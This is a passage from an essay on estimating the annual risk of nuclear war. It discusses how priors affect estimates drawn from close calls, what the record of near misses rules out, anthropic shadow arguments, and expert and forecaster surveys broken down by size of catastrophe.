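A more informed prior changes the result. Suppose an analyst has good reason to think that about one close call in 100 leads to war, and gives this belief the weight of 100 imaginary close calls. The estimated risk is then 0.21 percent a year with 20 real close calls, 0.47 percent with 60 and 1.14 percent with 1,000. The estimate rises with the length of the list because the analyst already has a fairly firm idea of how dangerous each incident is. The cancellation returns only when the list is long enough to outweigh that idea. So the argument shows only that counting close calls is useless to someone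 who knows nothing else about how dangerous they were.

The uniform prior also depends on what counts as one trial. Scoblic's forecasters argued that, with four possible outcomes and no information, each should get 25 percent. Scoblic answered that one could equally list containment on one battlefield in Ukraine, in one region and in the whole country as separate outcomes, which would make a large nuclear war look unlikely from the start. Similarly, the uniform prior means something different if the whole Cuban missile crisis is one trial than if each incident within it is.

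Additional peaceful endings hardly change the estimate, but a failure changes it a lot. One actual war among 60 close calls would double the uniform estimate, because the calculation would then include two wars instead of one. Counting the Petrov alarm as a mistake had a large effect on Lundgren's figures for the same reason.

### What sixty peaceful endings rule out

A list of peaceful endings limits how dangerous the incidents could have been on average. If 60 independent incidents had each carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance that all of them would end peacefully would have been 0.2 percent. At 1 percent each it would have been 55 percent, and at 0.1 percent each, 94 percent. An analyst can therefore reject 10 percent with some confidence, but the evidence favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by less than two to one.

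*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the usual shortcut for such limits. If an event has not happened in n trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. With 60 incidents, the limit is 5 percent per incident. At 0.75 incidents a year, that makes the annual limit 3.75 percent, or 3 divided by 80 years. With 600 incidents, the limit would fall to 0.5 percent per incident, but the rate would rise to 7.5 a year, so the annual limit would still be 3.75 percent. The number of incidents cancels out of the upper limit, as it does in the estimate.

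The same rule explains the 8 percent limit that Barrett and colleagues derived from 37 years without a war. Graves used a longer period to dismiss the top of their range. He calculated that a risk of 7 percent a year would have meant a 99 percent chance of at least one nuclear war in the 70 years since the first Soviet bomb test.

The 5 percent limit applies to the average incident, so some incidents could have been much more dangerous. If the Cuban crisis had a 50 percent chance of ending in nuclear war and the other 59 incidents had none, the chance of avoiding war in all 60 would still have been 50 percent. The limit also assumes that the incidents were independent. If only 20 of them were, a 10 percent danger in each would leave a 12 percent chance of avoiding war, which is too high to rule out that level of danger by the usual standard.

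There is no matching lower limit, because the record would be the same if nuclear war were impossible. The 95 percent test also doesn't give the probability that a rate at the limit is true. That probability depends on the prior as well, as the physics lecture notes *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) stress. At an annual risk of 3.75 percent, the expected number of nuclear wars in 80 years is three, and the chance of seeing none is 5 percent. If the only alternative were no risk at all, someone who began with even odds would now give that rate a 5 percent probability, and someone who began 99 percent sure of it would still be 83 percent sure. James Acton, whom Scoblic quotes, has studied nuclear weapons for more than fifteen years and believes in forecasting with probabilities, but he considers the chance of nuclear use so uncertain that he cannot estimate even its order of magnitude.

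### Fewer alarms in the past, fewer in the future

The same cancellation occurs within the larger calculation of the false-alarm model, which is why halving the alarms cuts the risk by less than half. Barrett and colleagues use a uniform prior for steps that have hardly ever gone wrong, such as the promotion of a serious alarm to an attack conference.

At the American rate of six serious alarms in seven years, the two countries together would have had about 63 in 37 years. Since none was promoted to an attack conference, the uniform prior gives a chance of promotion of about 1 in 65. Multiplying that by the alarm rate gives 2.6 attack conferences per century. If all the alarm rates, past and present, were half as high, there would have been about 32 alarms, the chance of promotion would rise to about 1 in 34, and the result would be 2.5 per century. In the full model, the change in the chance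 of promotion only partly offsets the change in the alarm rate, and the offset is strongest in the version where leaders might launch in calm times.

If there were fewer alarms from tomorrow, this part of the risk would fall in proportion, because the evidence from past alarms would stay the same. Close calls can therefore indicate whether the danger is rising or falling, even when their total is of little use for estimating its level.

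Peter Wildeford uses close calls this way in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (2022). He counts ten accidental incidents, none of them after 1995. He starts with a prior of roughly 10 percent that an incident escalates, which one commenter thought too high, and lowers it to 5 percent because all ten ended peacefully. Because incidents have become rarer, he puts the chance of another in the following decade at only 28 percent. He reports about a 2 percent chance of an accidental nuclear exchange in that decade, although multiplying 5 percent by 28 percent gives 1.4 percent. With either figure, the annual risk is at most a sixth of 1/T, and the falling rate of incidents accounts for much of the difference.

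Secrecy matters more to this argument than to the long-run average, because hidden incidents from before 1995 would barely change the average risk, while hidden incidents since then would undermine the trend. Another reader objected that releasing documents after about 25 years is an American practice, so other countries' incidents may never come to light. Even American files from the years after 1997 were still within that period when Wildeford wrote. An incomplete archive would therefore show roughly the same quiet stretch after 1995 whether or not close calls had become rarer. A third reader thought that China's move towards launch on warning had raised the risk of accident by at least half, which no count of past American and Soviet incidents can test.

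### When a near miss carries more information

The cancellation happens because the peaceful endings are the only evidence about q, so other evidence can prevent it. Hellman appeals to such evidence with his image of a coin on its edge, since he wants to know how close each crisis came to war as well as how it ended.

Reactor engineers already use a version of this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks mishaps at power plants by the chance that each would have led to reactor core damage, as described in its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. It counts a fault that leaves a plant in a weakened state as a precursor if the fault raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. Its review of 2024 lists, for example, a leaking oil valve on an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, caused by a failed gasket.

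Engineers can judge how close that leak came to causing a meltdown without waiting for one to happen. The generator matters if the plant loses outside power and the other safety systems also fail, and engineers have seen power cuts and equipment failures happen separately many times. They can multiply the rates of these events to estimate the risk, as long as they allow for causes that could disable several systems at once. Their estimate therefore rests on evidence other than the fact that the leak ended well.

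Nuclear warning systems provide this kind of evidence for one early step. The 999 American display conferences of 1977 to 1983 led to only six threat assessments, so about one alarm in 170 passed the first check. For the remaining steps, the counts are all zero, so the estimates again depend on a prior. A crisis could also weaken every check at once, which would make it wrong to multiply rates measured in calm times.

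Unlike historians of nuclear close calls, satellite operators can measure how far apart two objects are expected to pass. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) shows that turning this uncertain measurement into a probability of collision still requires a prior for the true distance, and suggests calling the result a "credibility of collision". The paper also outlines how to estimate the prior from data on the many past close passes. For the Petrov alarm, there is no measured distance and no large set of comparable alarms.

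In aviation and anaesthesia, investigators can study both near misses and accidents. They can find out which kinds of incident tend to precede a death and check whether preventing them saves lives. Bennett attributes the success of these efforts to outcomes being frequent and easy to identify, and to deliberate harm being either rare or mostly preventable at acceptable cost. Neither condition holds for nuclear weapons. The cases are few, governments hide them, and a leader might start a war on purpose, which no study of mechanical slips would predict.

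### One accident in a hundred near misses

Alexey Turchin, a writer on global catastrophes, tried to estimate the missing ratio using figures from industry. In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, he cites research finding 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, and other surveys finding 300, 600 or even 3,000. He chose 1 in 100 for nuclear war. At about one near miss a year, or perhaps more, he expected a global catastrophe within 50 to 100 years.

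If the ratio were right, it would break the cancellation, because it comes from outside the nuclear record. But it depends on what each industry calls a near miss. Turchin defines one as a case in which people broke safety rules and then took emergency measures to avoid disaster. The lists of nuclear close calls include much else, such as a leader's private thoughts about using the bomb. If American display conferences counted as near misses, there would be about 143 a year, and a ratio of 1 in 100 would imply more than one nuclear war a year. Even 1 in 3,000 would imply one about every 21 years from American alarms alone.

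One reader objected that a choice at the dangerous end of the range needed more support. The reader assumed 63 years of cold war per century, since the world had spent about 44 of the previous 70 years in one. With one near miss in each of those years and one nuclear winter per 100 near misses, the reader put the risk at 63 percent a century. The figure is 47 percent after allowing for the chance of more than one nuclear winter. With a near miss every ten years and a ratio of 1 in 3,000, the reader's estimate was 0.21 percent. Turchin replied that averaging 1 in 100 and 1 in 3,000 still gives about 1 in 200, because the average depends mostly on the more dangerous ratio. He thought accidents at nuclear power stations might be the best comparison, but found that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave ratios from a few to thousands.

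The averaging is correct as a prior, but it ignores the fact that the near misses ended peacefully. Suppose the two ratios start out equally likely and 60 near misses then end peacefully. The average falls to about 1 in 260, and at 0.75 near misses a year the annual risk of war is 0.28 percent. If there were 600 near misses, or 7.5 a year, the ratio of 1 in 100 becomes very unlikely. The average falls to about 1 in 2,800, and the annual risk is 0.27 percent. For any number of near misses between 60 and 600, the annual risk never goes much above 0.4 percent.

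The figure of 600 near misses is not far-fetched, because Turchin himself told another reader that the public probably knows of only one in ten, and Baum and colleagues list 60. If each of the 600 had carried a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war, the chance of reaching the present without one would have been 0.24 percent. Turchin accepts that if there were many more near misses than we know of, a ratio of 1 in 100 would mean that we live in an improbable world. The more obvious inference is that the ratio is too high for incidents of this kind, unless there is some reason to discount the world's survival as evidence.

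## Whether the survivors' record understates the danger

One reason to discount the survivors' record is that only survivors can look back. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises when some outcomes would leave nobody, or fewer people, to observe them. If every nuclear war killed everyone, historians would always find a past without one, however great the danger had been.

In December 2021, Julia Galef, host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, interviewed Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk. Galef said she would have given many of the near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis and Arkhipov's refusal aboard B-59, about a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. But with enough near misses at those odds, the absence of war becomes very surprising, which made her doubt her ability to judge them. If all 13 cases on the Chatham House list had carried that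 risk independently, the chance of getting through them would have been 2.4 percent. Ord agreed that a large combined risk was a sign that the estimates might be wrong. He added that hardly anyone had written about how to assign probabilities to events whose outcome is already known.

A listener asked online why neither of them had mentioned that each estimate might be reasonable, and that the total might look too high only because people in the worlds where catastrophe happened were not around to add it up.

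### The anthropic shadow

The listener's idea comes from research on natural disasters. Scientists often estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from how often they have happened. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this method systematically underestimates the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes we could not find in our own history because they would have prevented our existence.

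Their argument rests on a simple model, which Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out. Over some stretch of the past, a catastrophe had probability P of happening. If it happened, our ancestors had probability Q of surviving it. We know that we exist, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the catastrophe lies in our past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

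The share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is never higher than the true probability of catastrophe. Suppose that probability is 50 percent, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving a catastrophe. Of 200 planets like ours, 100 escape, and life survives on ten of the 100 that don't. Only ten of the 110 planets that still have life, or one in 11, have a catastrophe in their past. Inhabitants who took one in 11 for the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

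Ćirković calls this factor, (1 − P + PQ)/Q, the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. His example is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which by one speculative hypothesis cut the human population to about 1,000. People can't find traces of a past disaster that killed everyone, even if they have reason to expect one in the future.

### Thomas's reply

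Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the conclusion that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. What someone ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and that evidence is no weaker because they could not easily have had different evidence.

Thomas's test case, Supervolcano, repeats the single-event model many times. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and each eruption has a chance Q of sparing life on Earth. Jack, who belongs to the nth generation for some large n, knows Q and wants to estimate P. The geological record shows that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far, and none was fatal. Thomas holds that Jack should conclude that P is close to f, just as he would estimate the bias of a coin from a long run of tosses.

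This holds even if Q is zero and every eruption is fatal. In that case, Jack knows before he looks that the record will contain no eruptions, but Thomas thinks Jack should still conclude that eruptions are very rare. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, the chance of heads is probably close to zero. The observed frequency of zero is probably a slight underestimate, but the reason has nothing to do with observers.

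The opposite intuition comes from cases such as fishing with a coarse net. If Sarah's net has six-inch holes, she learns nothing about the small fish in a pond from catching only large ones, because the holes have no connection with what lives there. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, she could infer from the size of the holes that the pond had no small fish. Thomas compares Jack to Sarah with the purpose-made net, since the existence of an nth generation is itself evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from none of them having died of a heart attack, but he would learn a lot if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100.

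Thomas supports the comparison by moving from a coin to Jack in small steps. Jacob tosses a coin n times to estimate p, its chance of landing heads. His dog Gemma gets excited by portraits. Whenever the coin shows heads she may bark, and Jacob knows that the probability of this is 1 − q. She stays silent throughout. If Jacob counts k heads, the probability of any particular sequence of tosses together with her silence is

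pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

The last factor is the same for every value of p, so her silence doesn't change his estimate. Heads stands for an eruption, and a bark stands for a fatal one.

Thomas then replaces the coin with the Earth and Jacob with Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth's record and would have existed whatever happened here, so no part of our past is hidden from her. Her case still differs from Jacob's because a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and on some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, this should affect the probability she gives to an eruption. Thomas answers that in ordinary situations people should match their confidence to the known chances, and shouldn't have to work out how many people a coin toss will affect before saying it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. He expects this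 step to be controversial.

The final step extends the argument from Jill to Jack. They can share all their evidence, including the value of Q, the full record of eruptions and the fact that they both exist, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Whatever P is, someone with only the shared evidence could be either Jack or Jill, and Thomas sees no reason to think one more likely than the other. Learning which one they are therefore can't favour one value of P over another, so if Jill can trust the frequency, Jack can too.

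Thomas thinks the factor of 5.5 is correct but does not apply to Jack's question. It compares the true chance of an eruption with the frequency that survivors should expect to find if they already know the true chance, whereas Jack knows the frequency and wants to estimate the chance. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. But the record on surviving planets tends to show fewer eruptions than the true rate, which is a reason to adjust the observed rate upwards. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel.

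Suppose, for example, that there have been 11 generations and one eruption, Q is 10 percent, and Jack is deciding whether the true chance of an eruption is one in two or one in 11.

| Jack's evidence | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|
| Life survived eleven generations | One in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| The survivors' record has one eruption | One in two, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | One in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

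Jacob would get the same 72 to 1 from one head in eleven tosses. Thomas argues that Ćirković and his co-authors considered the second line of this table but neglected the first.

Thomas makes the same charge against a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall. They worried that a species might need a very long time before its members could study their own past, in which case observers would always find a long run of survival behind them. If that time were 200,000 years, about the age of our species, their correction for this would give our survival so far no weight as evidence. Thomas replies that reaching that age is strong evidence of a low rate. When he counts it, 200,000 years of survival again favours a rate of one in 100 million a year over one of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one.

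As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Thomas, but people still use the idea he criticised. akarlin (2025) applied it to world politics in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, and a reader objected that this was belief in magic under a new name.

### Close calls in place of eruptions

Thomas assumes that Jack knows Q. In the nuclear case, a close call takes the place of an eruption, and a war that leaves no observers takes the place of a fatal eruption. Q is then the chance that a close call ends peacefully, or one minus the escalation probability, and nobody knows it. Jack only wanted to know how often eruptions happen. The nuclear equivalent is how often close calls happen, which historians can roughly count, apart from those still hidden in closed archives. But people want to know how often close calls lead to war, which is P × (1 − Q).

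If Jacob doesn't know how excitable his dog is, her silence is evidence about her, though still not about the coin. A dog that stays quiet through many heads is probably a quiet dog. In the same way, sixty close calls that ended peacefully are evidence about the probability of escalation. Thomas's argument that Jack and Jill should agree still holds, because Jill doesn't know Q either. But his conclusion that the true rate is close to the observed one now applies only to close calls. The observed rate of nuclear war between nuclear-armed states is zero, and how far above zero the estimate should be depends on the prior.

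In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) illustrates the role of the prior with a calculation that starts in October 1962. Someone thinks the Cuban crisis had a 25 percent chance of leading to nuclear war and expects a 4 percent chance of an equally severe crisis each year, so they put the annual risk at 1 percent. Then 62 years pass without a war. If they were almost certain of the 1 percent, their estimate should fall only to 0.986 percent. If they thought anything from zero to about 5 percent was possible, it should fall to 0.637 percent.

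Dynomight compares a record of survival to a dinner at which each guest has to fire a revolver at their own head. If every revolver is either full or empty, the survivors know that theirs were empty. If every revolver has bullets in half of its chambers, the survivors have learned nothing about their guns. The reasoning would be the same for the remaining guests if everyone fired into the ground instead and went home if their gun went off. On this view, people who dismiss a safe record by saying "if you'd died, you wouldn't be here" usually mean that the record is too short to outweigh strong prior reasons to expect danger. For example, juggling chainsaws still looks dangerous after a friend has done it for a few months without an accident.

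Stuart Armstrong argues in *Anthropics made easy?* that humanity's survival of the Cold War raises the probability that it was fairly safe, because a safer Cold War made survival more likely. He blames confusion about this on the true statement that if two people are talking about the Cold War, humanity must have survived it, however dangerous it was. That statement concerns the probability of survival when we already know that people are around to talk. The question is how likely it is that the Cold War was fairly safe, given that humanity survived. Armstrong put the question to seven people at or around a conference of effective altruists, and five got it wrong.

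### A war that leaves survivors

The anthropic shadow is strongest for events that kill everyone, and a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive. Jeff Kaufman made this point in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), where MAD stands for mutually assured destruction. He reasoned that the selection effect is only as strong as the ratio of today's population to the population a war would have left.

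Working out the size of the effect requires a rule for reasoning about one's own existence, and philosophers have two main ones:

- **Self-sampling.** People should reason as if someone had picked them at random from all the observers who actually exist.
- **Self-indication.** People should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to the number of observers.

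To see how the rules differ, imagine 1,000 planets identical to the Earth in 1945. All face the same annual risk of nuclear war, either 0.1 percent or 2 percent, and the two are equally likely to begin with. After 80 years, about 923 planets would have avoided nuclear war at the lower risk and about 199 at the higher one. An ordinary update on 80 years without nuclear war compares only these two numbers, and favours the lower risk by 4.6 to 1.

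If a planet that has had a war has half as many people today as one that hasn't, 96 percent of all the people now alive would be on peaceful planets at the lower rate, and 33 percent at the higher rate. Someone who reasons by self-sampling compares these shares and favours the lower rate by only 2.9 to 1. If a war left nobody alive, everyone now living would be on a peaceful planet at either rate. The odds would then be 1 to 1, and 80 years of peace would carry no information about the rate, which is the anthropic shadow at full strength.

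Self-indication removes the difference. If half the population survived a war, 1.6 times as many people would be alive at the lower rate as at the higher one, so the odds would start at 1.6 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. Multiplying by 2.9 gives 4.6 again. If no one survived, the odds would start at 4.6 to 1 in favor of the lower rate and would not change.

| Population after a war, compared with no war | Odds for 0.1% over 2%, by self-sampling | Resulting average annual risk | Odds by self-indication |
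|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.6 to 1 | 0.44% | 4.6 to 1 |
| Half | 2.9 to 1 | 0.59% | 4.6 to 1 |
| A tenth | 1.4 to 1 | 0.89% | 4.6 to 1 |
| Nobody | 1 to 1 | 1.05% | 4.6 to 1 |

Even with no survivors, the correction in this example multiplies the estimated risk by only 2.4, from 0.44 to 1.05 percent. By comparison, the other uncertainties in Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model produced a 350-fold range. The correction can't raise the estimate above 1.05 percent, the average before looking at the record, because at most it stops 80 peaceful years from lowering that average.

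The self-sampling figures also depend on there being many Earths. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (SSA is the self-sampling assumption) works through a case with only one inhabited planet, where the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, with even odds between the two. Under both rules, people living after it should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because the chance of survival was 90 percent in one case and 1 percent in the other. Self-sampling makes no difference here because any history that reaches the present has the same population, whichever the risk was. For a single Earth, the 80 years of peace are likewise evidence for the lower rate, by 4.6 to 1.

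Even if the universe is large enough to contain many planets like ours, as it may well be, the answer depends on which people count as observers. The table counts only those alive today. Suppose everyone who lived before 1945 also counts, and that on each planet they outnumber today's population by ten to one. Self-sampling then favours the lower rate by about 4.3 to 1 even if a war leaves no survivors, because a planet's earlier inhabitants existed whether or not a war came later. The shadow keeps its full strength only if those earlier inhabitants are not counted.

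Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that "qualified observers" appeared only about 50 years ago. He lists nuclear war among the catastrophes that people may have underestimated because of the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because survivors cannot observe disasters that would have killed them. He also thinks this bias could hide how fragile the world is. A planet that has survived by luck may be like an overinflated balloon, which a small human action could burst.

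Turchin's strongest examples are geological. If some process sterilised half of all Earth-like planets every 100 million years, the chance of a planet lasting the Earth's 4.5 billion years would be about one in 35 trillion, so any survivors would have been extraordinarily lucky. A 2 percent annual risk of nuclear war would leave about one planet in five without such a war after 80 years, so survival would take much less luck and a selection effect could hide much less of the danger.

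There is no agreement on which rule is right, and both have strange consequences. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be a billion or a trillion, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Your exact place in the birth order would be 1,000 times as likely if the total were a billion, so you should be almost certain that humanity will end soon. Self-indication cancels this result, but only by favouring the trillion 1,000 to 1 before you know anything except that you exist. Thomas avoids choosing between the rules by relying on known chances instead, and he gets the ordinary update. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that a person's own survival is some evidence that a large proportion of humanity survived.

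Partial survival is also a problem for anyone who uses the shadow to argue that the danger was high, a point Taylor credits to Michael Vassar. If nuclear wars were common and many people lived through them, a typical observer would be living after one. With a 2 percent annual risk and half the population surviving, two-thirds of people now alive would have a nuclear war in their past. We have no such war in our past, which counts against the higher rate.

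### Adding up the close calls

The same arithmetic applies to Galef's estimates. If 13 close calls had each carried a 25 percent chance of war, the chance of peace would have been 2.4 percent; at 2 percent each, it would have been 77 percent. An ordinary update favours the lower figure by 32 to 1. Self-sampling over many Earths still favours it by about 19 to 1 if a war leaves half the population, and by about 5 to 1 if it leaves a tenth. The anthropic explanation can save the 25 percent estimate only if a war leaves almost no survivors. Ord's suspicion that the estimates were too high is much easier to defend, although Galef could keep 25 percent for the Cuban missile crisis if she lowered it for most of the others. Ord had already written in *The Precipice* that selection effects did not seem to have distorted the historical record much, though he noted that only a handful of papers had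 examined the question.

Another objection is that the anthropic explanation would be of little use even if it were true. The 2014 post *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* compares the absence of nuclear war to the fact that King George VI had five siblings. If he had had six, nobody would know that he had five, so one could "explain" the number by pointing out that people know it. Someone who asks why there was no nuclear war usually wants to know whether it was chance or whether they had misjudged how leaders and weapons systems behave, and the anthropic answer doesn't help them decide.

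A reader commenting on the post used the example of Martians ten years before Thomas did. Martian historians who asked how the Earth avoided blowing itself up could not answer that they would otherwise not exist, and the reader thought the right answer should not depend on who was asking. Another reader disagreed, arguing that most observers will find that their own planet survived, so people on Earth have less reason than Martians to be surprised that the Earth did. This is true if the danger was high and wars leave few survivors, but it doesn't show that the danger was high. Jack has less reason than Jill to be surprised that his planet survived, but Thomas argues that both should draw the same conclusion about the volcano.

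## Estimates by size of catastrophe

An estimate of nuclear risk can depend far more on which event it covers than on any correction for the survivors' viewpoint. The chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon differs from the chance of a war that kills millions, and the chance of human extinction is much smaller than either.

Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2019), estimated a 1.1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, and 0.38 percent for a war between the United States and Russia. She drew partly on superforecasters, people whose past predictions in large tournaments were unusually accurate. Both of her figures are simple averages, and they match the means of these annual rates:

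| Source | Event | Any nuclear war | US–Russian war |
|---|---|---|---|
| History since 1945 | One war in 74 years | 1.4% | |
| Survey of 79 experts for Senator Richard Lugar, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 2.21% | |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, 2008 | Nuclear wars kill a million people by 2100 | 0.39% | |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | A state's nuclear attack kills someone before 2021 | 0.40% | 0.01% |
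| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | War caused by a false alarm | | 0.9% |
| Poll of 50 security experts, 2015 | NATO–Russian nuclear war within 20 years | | 0.24% |
| Average | | 1.1% | 0.38% |

Because each source gets equal weight, the weakest ones account for most of the 1.1 percent. Half comes from the Lugar survey, whose ten-year period had ended without an attack, as Rodriguez notes. Almost a third comes from the bombings of 1945, although she warns readers not to rely much on that rate.

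Nearly four-fifths of Rodriguez's 0.38 percent average comes from the false-alarm model, which leaves out deliberate attacks. She included the model because she expected most of the danger to come from accidents. Her average would have been 0.75 percent if she had used the model's mean of 2 percent instead of its median, and about 0.13 percent without the model.

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 percent is much lower than the others, but it covers only the period up to the end of 2020. It also depends on the assumption that most of the risk of a fatal nuclear attack on Russia comes from a war with the United States. One reader asked why it was given the same weight as the others, and would have bet on the superforecasters because of their track record.

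Other readers preferred a geometric mean, which gives 0.13 percent for a US–Russian war. This method does well in forecasting tournaments, but a single estimate close to zero can sharply lower the result. If the superforecasters had estimated 0.0001 percent, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.03 percent, while the simple average would have stayed near 0.38 percent. Rodriguez would have preferred a formal Bayesian update but did not have time for one. The larger problem is that the sources describe different events, which no method of averaging can fix.

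### Surveys by number of deaths

The 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom separated wars by size. Rodriguez converts the answers to annual probabilities of 0.39 percent for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, 0.12 percent for one that kills a billion, and 0.011 percent for one that causes human extinction. By these estimates, about a third of the wars that killed a million people would kill a billion, and about one in 35 would cause extinction.

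The Forecasting Research Institute has since run two more careful exercises. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and the chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

The second exercise, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters between March and May 2024. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

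| Event | Who, and when | Chance over the whole period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
| A million deaths by 2100 | 2008 survey | 30% | 0.39% |
| 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
| | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 12 experts, 2022 | 8% | 0.11% |
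| | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.05% |
| A billion deaths by 2100 | 2008 survey | 10% | 0.12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 2008 survey | 1% | 0.011% |
| | Experts, 2022 | 0.55% | 0.007% |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.074% | 0.001% |

The estimated rates fall as the death toll rises, but not smoothly. In 2024, superforecasters gave about the same annual rate for 10 million deaths as superforecasters had given in 2022 for some 800 million. Either they thought almost any war that killed 10 million people would kill about 800 million, or these small probabilities are too rough to compare.

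The annual rates also depend on using the right period. PS21 (2015), the think tank behind the poll of security experts in Rodriguez's average, reported a 6.8 percent chance of catastrophic nuclear war within 20 years, or 0.35 percent a year. Williams and colleagues say in one place that the poll covers 25 years and in another that its period ends in 2030, and they convert the same 6.8 percent to 0.45 percent a year.

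Estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts in 2024 put the probability of 10 million deaths by 2045 between 1 and 18.5 percent, or roughly 0.05 to 1 percent a year. Because a quarter of them gave 18.5 percent or more, their mean must have been above 6 percent. The median estimate in a separate sample of 401 members of the public was 10 percent.

Experts thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, but they gave it only about a fifth to a quarter of the total risk. They split the rest among China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and other conflicts. A quarter of the 0.25 percent annual risk is about 0.06 percent. Hellman's estimate for a major war between the United States and Russia is 1 percent a year, more than fifteen times as high.

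The survey by Williams and colleagues can be compared with the false-alarm model by Barrett and colleagues because it uses their definition of an inadvertent detonation. The median expert put the chance of a nuclear launch on a false alarm anywhere in the world before 2030 at 1.3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1 percent. The model's median estimate for the United States and Russia alone is 0.9 percent a year, which implies about 5 percent over the same period.

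The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert said that a deliberate nuclear attack before 2030 would quadruple the chance of a catastrophe by 2045, from 5 percent to about 20 percent. If one nuclear attack in five leads to catastrophe, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe requires about a 25 percent chance of an attack by 2045. But the experts put the chances of a deliberate attack and an inadvertent attack before 2030 at only about 1 percent each, a rate that would give less than 10 percent by 2045. They may have expected the danger to grow after 2030. The mismatch may also come partly from combining medians, since the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on another.

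### Forecasts during the war in Ukraine

Scoblic's discussion with forecasters in 2022 was also about the size of a war. The forecasters were Samotsvety (2022), a group with a strong tournament record, and several colleagues. In the second week of March, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they put the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia in the next month at 0.067 percent, or about 0.8 percent a year. If one occurred, they gave an 18 percent chance that it would lead to a nuclear strike on central London.

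They thought Rodriguez's 0.38 percent was too high for the years since the Cold War, because governments had learned from close calls and had better ways to calm a crisis. Scoblic thought it was too low, and put the risk before the invasion at 0.65 percent. He pointed out that the hotline they cited as new dated from 1963, and that most US–Russian arms control agreements had since collapsed. For the year after the invasion, he estimated a 5 percent chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia and a 25 percent chance that such a war would turn nuclear, for a combined risk of 1.25 percent.

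The two sides were closer on whether a nuclear exchange would happen than on what would follow. Scoblic put the chance of a strike on London, given an exchange, at 65 percent, while the other side put it at 18 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives an annual chance of a strike on London of about 0.8 percent on his figures and 0.14 percent on theirs. He objected that 18 percent implied a confident answer to the long-disputed question of whether anyone could limit a nuclear war once it had begun. He quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. That is weak evidence, since the planners may have designed the exercise to practise for global nuclear war.

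By October Russia was losing ground, and Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16 percent chance that it would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Tegmark's one-in-six estimate, from the same month, was for all-out war between the United States and Russia. Samotsvety put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine at 1.6 percent, about a tenth of Tegmark's estimate for a larger war.

The 1.6 percent estimate depends on how Samotsvety combined its members' forecasts. Seven forecasters estimated the chance that nuclear use in Ukraine would lead to nuclear conflict elsewhere within a year, and their answers ranged from 0.001 to 40 percent. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 9.6 percent. The same method with all seven answers gives 3.5 percent, and a simple average gives 14.5 percent.

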